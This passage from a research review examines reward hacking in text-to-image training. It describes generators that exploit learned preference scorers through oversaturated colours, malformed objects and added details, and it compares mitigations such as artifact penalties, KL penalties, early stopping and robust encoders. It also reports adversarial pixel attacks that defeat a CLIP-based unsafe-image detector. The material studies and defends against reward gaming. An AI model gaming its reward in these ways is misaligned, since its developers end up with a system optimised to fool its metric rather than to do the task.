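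The most direct way to train a generator for a high score is to trace the score's gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues did this in 2023 with DRaFT. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, they reported that trained generators sometimes lost variety and produced visual patterns typical of the reward used. Zhang, Tzeng, Du and Kislyuk hypothesized in 2024 that direct gradients make gaming more likely than reinforcement learning does. This is plausible because the gradient gives the change that raises the score fastest.

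Over thousands of prompts, both kinds of training average out much of a scorer's random error but keep its consistent biases, such as the single direction that most raises the LAION predictor's score.

### A generator trained on HPSv2

For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained Janus-Pro, an open generator, by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. They compared four rewards:

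- HPSv2.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the requested objects.
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image fits its prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores but made the generator worse at drawing the requested objects and the relations between them. Backgrounds became vivid and colours unnaturally saturated. The metrics collapsed soon after about 1,200 steps. Someone monitoring only an aesthetic predictor before then would have thought training was going well.

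Training on Grounding DINO or ORM made the generator better at including the requested objects, but its scenes became plainer, and its HPSv2 and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier improvements, but the colours were still oversaturated. PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards.

All four rewards also led to malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The larger version of Janus-Pro, with seven billion parameters instead of one billion, showed similar trends.

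The same paper also has evidence that training on HPSv2 can help. It reports marks given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the WISE benchmark, where the best possible mark is 1. ArtifactReward, in the last row of each group, is an extra reward for images without malformed objects.

| Generator | Reward | Fit to prompt | Realism | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | None (before training) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
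| Janus-Pro 1B | HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | None (before training) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPSv2 improved the small generator's ratings for looks, realism and fit to the prompt, presumably before the collapse. For the large generator, it improved looks but lowered the other two. We would expect this difference from the selection arithmetic, because a strong generator has fewer real improvements left to make than a weak one, so more of its gain comes from bias.

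Ban and colleagues found a similar difference between two newer generators when they had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compare images from before and after training. FLUX.2-dev trained on PickScore won 46% of comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4, which Arena voters rate higher, won only 33% after training on PickScore and a reward for legible text. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rates were somewhat higher, at 52% for FLUX.2-dev and 40% for Ideogram-4. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the generators differ in many other ways and language models did the judging.

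### Malformed objects cost nothing

To find out why training didn't prevent malformed objects, the Janus-Pro researchers assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible faults. A good scorer should give the clean image the higher score.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy (a tie counts half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
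| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

HPSv2 did not do significantly better than chance. The LAION predictor scored the faulty image higher more often than the clean one, by a margin that guessing would produce only about 2% of the time. ImageReward did clearly better than chance but scored the faulty image higher in nearly a third of the pairs. UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a vision-language model, was usually right when its two scores differed, but it gave many pairs equal scores. In training, a tie is less harmful than a wrong answer because it doesn't reward the fault, but it doesn't discourage the fault either.

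When people use a scorer only to evaluate images, its failure to detect malformed images may hardly matter, because missing a rare fault barely lowers accuracy. It also doesn't affect the ranking of two generators that make malformed images equally often.

Training can make a rare fault common even when the fault itself doesn't raise the score. Suppose that 2% of a generator's images are malformed at first, for example with an extra arm. One possible change to the generator raises its average score by 0.10, perhaps by making colours brighter, but doubles the number of malformed images. Another raises the score by 0.09 and leaves that number unchanged. If the scorer can't detect malformed objects, training favours the first change. After five such choices, 64% of the images are malformed, and the score has risen each time.

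### Adding a penalty for faults

The Janus-Pro researchers designed ArtifactReward to penalize faults in images. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to answer yes or no to whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The researchers used about 200 labelled images to improve the question they asked the model, rather than to train the model itself. An automatic procedure collected the model's mistakes, proposed new wordings and kept those that best separated clean images from faulty ones. In the final question, the researchers told the model to look for faults such as odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, but to ignore deliberate style and surreal content. If the 202 test pairs overlap with the images used to refine the question, the 80% accuracy is an overestimate.

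Adding ArtifactReward to each of the four original rewards, and to a fifth combination from earlier work, raised the small generator's realism score by 0.06 to 0.15. With HPSv2, the aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. For the large generator trained on HPSv2, adding ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism, but fit to the prompt stayed slightly below its original level.

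These gains are encouraging, but they were measured by GPT-4o and other automatic judges, not by people. ArtifactReward is also a learned scorer, and it still scored the faulty image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. A longer or stronger training run might produce images with faults that it misses.

How the penalty enters the reward may also matter. Ban and colleagues built detectors for two exploits they had noticed during training: garbled text that nobody requested, and photographic realism where the prompt asked for another style. In one version, the generator earned points for avoiding these exploits. In another, a detected exploit cancelled any positive preference reward for that image, but avoiding the exploit earned nothing extra. With PickScore as the preference reward, the first version won 42% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev and the second won 57%. Unlike a veto, points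 for passing a detector give the generator something new to game. But the same training recipe without detectors won 58%, so the veto avoided the harm done by the extra points without improving the overall result.

### Staying close to the original generator

A more general precaution is to penalise the generator for changing too much. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual goal of training as maximising

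average reward − β × KL

KL measures how far the trained generator's distribution of images has moved from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As He and colleagues explain, the best possible generator under this rule makes image x with probability

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the original probability and R(x) the reward. If two images were equally likely at first and one scores 2 points higher, it becomes about 55 times as likely as the other when β is 0.5. When β is 0.25, it becomes about 3,000 times as likely.

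Applying this rule to the normal model raises average quality by var(Q)/β and average bias by var(B)/β. With variances of 0.25 for quality and 1 for bias, bias makes up 80% of the score gain for any β. The penalty limits how far the generator moves but doesn't increase the share of the gain that comes from quality.

He and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this precaution. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to check requested objects, colours, counts and positions. Although GenEval isn't a preference scorer, generators can game it in the same way. They used HPSv3, which wasn't part of the reward, as an outside check. A higher diversity figure means that images for the same prompt differ more.

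| Training | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the generator learned the task, but its HPSv3 score and diversity fell sharply. The penalty prevented both declines but reduced the improvement on the task by more than a third. Longer training can recover the task accuracy, but it makes the side effects worse. With another training algorithm and a penalty, GenEval accuracy rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200. Over the same period, HPSv3 fell from 11.5 to 10.0, and the LAION aesthetic score, which was 5.07 for the original generator, fell from 4.87 to 4.55.

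GARDO, the researchers' own method, penalises only suspicious images, which are those the training reward ranks much higher than two other scorers do, ImageReward and the LAION predictor. About 10% of images are penalised. GARDO updates the reference generator from time to time so that the penalty doesn't hold training back indefinitely. It also gives larger rewards to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

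On GenEval, GARDO came close to raising the target score without lowering the others, although HPSv3 still ended slightly below its starting point. The method can detect only faults on which the scorers disagree. If the reward and both other scorers overrate the same malformed image, GARDO accepts the high score. The test with 202 pairs suggests that this will happen, because the LAION predictor doesn't give malformed objects lower scores and ImageReward often misses them.

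He et al. also trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning added unnecessary and sometimes unwanted details. GARDO reduced this and gave better results on scorers not used in training.

### Stopping in time

The simplest precaution is to stop training before the pictures get worse. In the saturation example, stopping at v = 1 would keep all of the improvement without any of the damage. But someone has to notice when training has passed that point, and they can't tell from the score.

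Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested whether simple statistics could reveal that a scorer was being gamed, and which one. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by direct gradients on four scorers (CLIP, HPSv2, and the same group's earlier ICT and HP scores). At step 200, experts saw oversaturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes, and attributed them to HPSv2. For one prompt the researchers tracked, the averages and spreads of the scores showed nothing unusual at that step, and the average HPSv2 score had fallen slightly, from 0.256 to 0.253. A measure of change in the score distributions jumped, but it did so for all four scorers at once, so it couldn't identify the one responsible.

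They therefore had GPT-4o inspect the images every 100 steps, using examples of the damage typical of each scorer. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images. When it found damage, they removed the scorer responsible and returned to an earlier version of the generator. They removed HPSv2 at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and kept their own two scorers.

The paper calls those two "strong" because they predict preferences with about 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPSv2. The gap is exaggerated, because part of the test came from Pick-High, where the researchers themselves had decided which image should be preferred.

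Ba and colleagues also argue that generators game scorers because training uses the same target for every prompt, even though some prompts allow higher scores than others. In their formula, the usual loss is a constant C minus the total reward. The problem is that this loss keeps pushing the generator to raise the reward, even when a picture is already good enough. The value of C can't be the problem, since changing it has no effect on the gradient.

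Their method sets a stopping point for each prompt. Before training, the original generator makes 50 images per prompt, and the researchers keep those that no other image beats on all the scorers. Training then moves the scores of new images towards those of this group, so the first targets are scores that the generator has already reached with ordinary pictures. Later, when only the two "strong" scorers remain, the targets come from the current generator's best images and can keep rising.

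The researchers compared this with training on single scorers, using the best saved version of each generator. Training on HPSv2 alone raised the HPSv2 score for 88% of prompts, but raised the CLIP score for only 37% and the HP score for 42%. Their own method improved all four scores at once for only 17% of prompts, compared with 8% for HPSv2 alone and 14% for the best alternative.

Ten annotators preferred the new method's images to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons, and to the HPSv2-trained generator's in 74%. These figures are so close that training on HPSv2 probably did little to improve the images, even at the best stopping point. If preferences are consistent across the comparisons, the HPSv2-trained generator would beat the original only about 53% of the time. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/93, which suggests that each comes from about 93 comparisons,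 too few to distinguish 53% from no improvement.

Ban and colleagues' results also suggest that stopping training at the right time isn't enough. They saved each generator every 30 training steps up to step 150 and reported only the version that Gemini judged best. Even so, the version of Ideogram-4 trained for PickScore and legible text lost two thirds of its comparisons with the original.

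## Whether better encoders, more data or combined scorers fix the weakness

If one part of a scorer causes the weakness, replacing that part should make the scorer harder to game. Researchers have replaced nearly every part, including the encoder, the votes and the single score. Some also update the scorer while the generator trains. Few changed only one thing at a time, but some comparisons come close to isolating a single change.

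### The same votes with a different encoder

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer on the same mixture of human choices as HPSv3, but used an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, as the encoder. A network that can draw a convincing hand should contain information about what a convincing hand looks like. The scorer adds a little noise to the finished picture, passes it through the generator with the prompt, and takes the internal values from four of the generator's 38 layers. A small head turns these values into a score.

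With only the head trained, the scorer predicted 72.3% of the choices in HPSv3's test set. Fine-tuning the generator as well raised this to 77.6%, slightly above HPSv3's 76.9%.

Yang and colleagues then used each scorer as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with matching settings. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave marks out of 10 to the model's pictures for 2,048 prompts. The table shows the average marks over 18 points in training.

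| Generator | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained on DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

DiT-Reward gave better pictures throughout, but it didn't prevent gaming. Its score kept rising after the outside scores had peaked, and visible signs of gaming appeared around step 1,020 in both runs. Faces and objects became rigid and turned toward the camera, invented details accumulated, and the pictures converged on one style.

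The two runs also went wrong in different ways. The HPSv3 run increased saturation and contrast. The DiT-Reward run tended towards muted colours, added faces that didn't belong, and followed the prompt less well late in training. Both scorers learned from the same votes, so the votes alone can't explain why HPSv3 favours strong colour. The encoder probably contributes, although HPSv3 also uses a different loss. The faults that the runs share suggest a common cause, such as the votes, the generator or the training method. With one run per scorer and no human ratings, it is hard to be more specific.

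### An encoder that resists invisible changes

Pixel changes too faint to see can turn CLIP's embedding and so raise a score. If the encoder is to blame, adversarial training should help. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this with two training methods. One of them, FARE, adjusts the encoder to minimise

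max over δ of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, x is a picture and δ is a change of at most 4 steps out of 255 to each pixel value. For every training picture, a search finds the change that moves the embedding furthest from its original position, and training then reduces that distance. The other method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to name the object in a picture correctly despite such changes.

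The researchers tested the encoders on a task in which people had chosen which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. An attack then altered the reference picture, again by at most 4 steps, to make the encoder choose wrongly.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained with FARE | 87.2% | 65.4% |
| The same, trained with TeCoA | 89.1% | 74.9% |
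| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| The same, trained with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but here accuracy rose. The protection is incomplete, though. On a second dataset, of small patches from distorted photographs, the FARE version of ViT-L/14 was only 14.2% accurate under attack, below the 50% that guessing would give.

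ViT-L/14 is also the encoder inside the LAION predictor. Croce and colleagues attacked LAION's detector for sexual images, which is also a small head on that encoder, though they didn't attack the predictor itself. The detector recognised 99.6% of unsafe images before the attack and 28.2% after changes of up to 8 steps, even though the attack used only the encoder. An attack that also used the head reduced the detection rate to zero. This is good evidence that a new head on ordinary CLIP would remain open to invisible changes.

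FARE keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures close to the original ones, so LAION's existing head might work on the robust encoder with little or no retraining. For the same reason, it would probably still give higher scores to oil paintings and popular subjects. Robust encoders make it harder to raise a score without visibly changing the picture, but a generator could still raise it by adding saturated light. Croce and colleagues tested their encoders for judging similarity, searching for images and filtering them, but not as rewards for generators, so their results don't show how much gaming such an encoder would prevent in training.

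### Newer pictures and a scorer that adapts

HPSv3++ tests a different explanation, that scorers fail because generators produce pictures unlike those the scorers learned from. It replaces the Qwen2-VL encoder with the newer Qwen3-VL, adds human choices between pictures from a recent generator, Qwen-Image, and then adapts the scorer to different generators and stages of reward training.

To learn from the new choices without forgetting the old ones, they compared two gradients at each step, g for the new data and r for the old. If following g would make the scorer worse on the old data, they removed the conflicting part:

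g′ = g − (g·r / ‖r‖²) r

In the last stage, the scorer also receives an estimate of how capable the generator is and a number for how far its training has progressed. The developers trained this stage partly on unrated pictures. They rewarded the scorer for spreading out the scores within a group of pictures and for ranking pictures from different generators in the expected order.

*HPSv3++* reports the accuracy of each version on HPSv3's test set and on two new ones, for looks and for fit to the prompt.

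| Version | HPSv3's test set | New, looks | New, fit to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 with Qwen2-VL | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 with Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training on the new choices | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| Full HPSv3++ | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The newer encoder alone hardly helped on the old test set and did worse on the new ones. Most of the final gain came from the last stage. On HPSv3's test set, some of that gain may come from recognising which generator made a picture, since the last stage trains the scorer to do this. But this can't explain the gains on the new test sets, where every picture comes from Qwen-Image.

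The developers also stress that HPSv3++ spreads its scores more widely as the generator trains. In one example, its spread rose from 1.23 to 2.67, while HPSv3's fell from 1.07 to 0.82. A wider spread doesn't by itself improve the signal, because reward training commonly divides each score by the spread of its group.

HPSv3++ gave mixed results as a reward. The table shows scores on GenEval (the test for requested objects) and CLIP similarity for three generators after 500 training steps.

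| Generator | GenEval before | GenEval, HPSv3 | GenEval, HPSv3++ | CLIP, HPSv3 | CLIP, HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.276 | 0.261 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.903 | 0.263 | 0.246 |
| SDXL | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.831 | 0.293 | 0.293 |

On FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3++ turned a loss on GenEval into a gain. But on two of the three generators, CLIP similarity ended lower than with HPSv3. That might be harmless, because extra detail that the prompt doesn't mention can lower CLIP similarity, but the pictures might also have drifted from their prompts.

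Twelve people compared Qwen-Image trained on each scorer, using 100 prompts, and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. They didn't compare either version with the original Qwen-Image, so the study can't show whether training improved the pictures. The developers also used aggressive training settings, which they say make both scorers easier to game, and they report that the visible difference between the two shrinks under milder settings. HPSv3++ may therefore have won some of the comparisons because it damaged the pictures less under aggressive training.

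### Five million votes

Ban and colleagues trained their Arena scorer on votes cast from April 2025 to June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. They built it on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model roughly four times the size of the one HPSv3 uses. PickScore was trained on far fewer votes, and on older ones, so if the weakness comes from too few votes or outdated pictures, the Arena scorer should be much harder to game than PickScore.

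When each scorer was the only preference reward, with no checks on content, it usually wasn't. The table shows how often the trained generator beat the original. (Ideogram-4 also had a reward for legible text in both cases.)

| Generator | Judge | Arena scorer | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51% | 46% |
| FLUX.2-dev | GPT-5.4 | 42% | 52% |
| Ideogram-4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27% | 33% |
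| Ideogram-4 | GPT-5.4 | 29% | 40% |

PickScore did better in three of the four comparisons. More votes did help once other rewards constrained the generator. FLUX.2-dev then won 54% of comparisons with a scorer trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with either 100,000 or 500,000, and 64% with the full set. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it isn't clear how much the last five million votes added.

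Ban and colleagues also tried to make the scorer less sensitive to colour. During training, they randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of every picture by up to 5% and added faint noise. This should stop the scorer from relying on a tiny difference in saturation, because the random change often reverses it. The changes offer little protection against a generator that raises saturation by 30%, because they are too small to hide that difference. The paper has no comparison with a scorer trained without them, so their effect is unknown.

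### Separate rewards for what votes miss

A vote for one picture doesn't record whether the voter checked details in the prompt, such as the number of chairs. Averaging two preference scorers, such as HPSv2 and PickScore, doesn't supply that missing information. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues also used their yes-or-no checklist for each prompt as a reward, scoring each picture by the share of questions that a vision-language model answers yes. If a prompt asks for a round logo and the picture has no logo, "Is the logo round?" automatically counts as no, so the generator can't earn points for the roundness of something else.

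The checklist measures qualities that an ordinary preference reward misses. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 for 1,000 steps steadily raised the HPSv3 score but lowered the checklist score by about 14%. Training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and the checklist together raised both scores. The checklist score rose by 10.5%, compared with 6.8% from training on the checklist alone. However, both scores were training targets, so their rise doesn't rule out gaming.

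If the preference scores for a group of pictures vary by 2 points and the checklist scores vary by 0.05, the checklist has almost no influence on a plain sum of the two. The researchers therefore put both scores on a common scale before adding them.

In the later work with Arena votes, Ban and colleagues kept the checklist and added a reward for leaving out things the user hadn't asked for. They also used their veto against garbled text and unwanted photorealism, two exploits they had found by examining 205 failures. The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, with Gemini as the judge.

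| Rewards | With Arena scorer | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 51% | 46% |
| Checklist only | 37% | 37% |
| Preference and checklist | 59% | 58% |
| Plus penalty for additions, all prompts | 60% | 52% |
| Plus penalty for additions, strict prompts only | 64% | 58% |
| The same, plus exploit detectors | 63% | 57% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66% | 63% |

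The checklist made the biggest difference, adding 8 points with the Arena scorer and 12 with PickScore. But used alone, it made the generator worse than the original, because the pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style. The penalty for additions helped most when it applied only to prompts that left little room for invention, about 31% of the training set. Extra flowers may please someone who asks for an Impressionist country road, but not someone who asks for a logo on a plain background. The detectors made no measurable difference with the Arena scorer either.

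Explicit questions can also be gamed. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference scores and the checklist added a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because a clearly visible toy makes a yes answer more likely. The model answering the questions also makes mistakes, which a generator could exploit. In the *Arena-T2I Hard* tests, the model used for training disagreed with a human annotator on about one in 12 of 1,810 questions (91.9% agreement).

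The finished generators scored higher than the originals in blind votes by people on the Arena website. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original, and Ideogram-4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, or about 53%. This is the best evidence that training on combined rewards can help strong generators. But the scorer's training data comes from the same website, so voters and scorer may share biases. The evidence for each separate part is weaker, because it comes from language models and a single training run per version.

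### A scorer that keeps learning

All the scorers above stay fixed while the generator trains, apart from the adjustments built into HPSv3++. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead retrained the scorer while the generator was training. They used Qwen-Image to make eight reference pictures for each prompt. Whenever pictures from the generator, Stable Diffusion 3, scored higher on average than the references, the researchers took this as a sign of gaming. They then trained the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references higher and the generator's pictures lower.

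This is a fairly clean test of whether the fixed scorer is part of the problem, because the encoder and the original votes stay the same. People preferred the resulting images to those from ordinary training on PickScore in 70.0% of comparisons, though the paper says in one place that they were judging image quality and in another that they were judging looks. Ordinary training had reduced image quality below the original generator's. Retraining lessened the damage, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that PickScore's bias remained and still tended to reduce image quality.

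They therefore replaced PickScore with DINO, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. They froze it and trained a small head to tell reference pictures from generated ones, using both the whole picture and random patches. A generator trained this way beat the original on looks in 72.4% of comparisons.

The choice of DINO probably doesn't fully explain this, because an earlier DINO model fell from 90.2% to 1.1% accuracy under attack in Croce and colleagues' tests. The head's continued training may matter more, since it can learn to recognise an exploit soon after it appears. The method also defines quality as resemblance to Qwen-Image, so if Qwen-Image draws hands badly or favours one kind of face, the reward doesn't push the generator to do better. Because the reward doesn't include the prompt, an attractive picture of the wrong subject could still score well.

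### Does agreement with people predict resistance to gaming?

Most developers present a new scorer by showing that it agrees with people more often than older scorers do. *AutoRubric-T2I* is useful for testing whether higher agreement makes a scorer a better reward, because its scorer agrees with people less often than HPSv3 does on HPSv3's test set.

The method needs only 256 human choices. A language model explains why people preferred one picture in each pair and turns the explanations into general rules. A vision-language model then estimates the probability that a picture satisfies each rule. The score is a weighted sum:

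score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₀p₂₀

Each p is the probability for one rule, and each w is that rule's weight. A regression chooses the weights that best predict the human choices and drops rules that add little. The language model then uses the pairs that the current rules get wrong to propose new rules, over ten rounds.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with different rewards and tested it on two instruction-following benchmarks, TIIF and UniGenBench++. AutoRule, which they adapted from text scoring, also uses written rules but weights them equally.

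| Reward | Accuracy on HPSv3's test set | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 74.0% | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 62.8% | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 63.9% | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

HPSv3 was about 10 points more accurate than either set of rules but gave the worst results on all four tests. Training on it made the generator worse on UniGenBench++. When one prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball, the generator trained on HPSv3 added a person and received a high score for it. AutoRule's results are close to AutoRubric-T2I's on three of the four tests, so asking explicit questions seems to matter more than weighting them well.

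The comparison favours rules in one respect, because the benchmarks measure whether pictures follow instructions rather than how good they look. Thirty people also chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They picked the AutoRubric-T2I version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, which supports the result, though the sample of prompts is small. The training runs lasted at most 500 steps. Yang and colleagues saw obvious gaming only at about twice that length, with a larger generator, so longer training might expose weaknesses in the rules too.

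Accuracy also depends on the test set. On MMRB2, a newer collection of comparisons between recent generators, AutoRubric-T2I reached 62.5% and HPSv3 59.4%. Agreement with people on recent pictures and difficult prompts may therefore predict how useful a scorer is as a reward better than agreement on its own test set does. HPSv3 also does worse than guessing on prompts for unconventional pictures, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

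The other comparisons gave mixed results. DiT-Reward was slightly more accurate than HPSv3 and led to better pictures, but gaming appeared at a similar stage. HPSv3++ was much more accurate and won its user study, but it can still be gamed under strong pressure. In each case the more accurate scorer also differed in its encoder, training data or method, so accuracy may not explain the results.

A direct test would train a separate copy of one generator against each of many scorers of known accuracy, with equal optimization pressure. At regular intervals, people would compare each copy's pictures with those from the original generator. They would also choose between pairs of pictures from the same trained copy, so that researchers could measure each scorer's accuracy on the pictures its own reward had produced.
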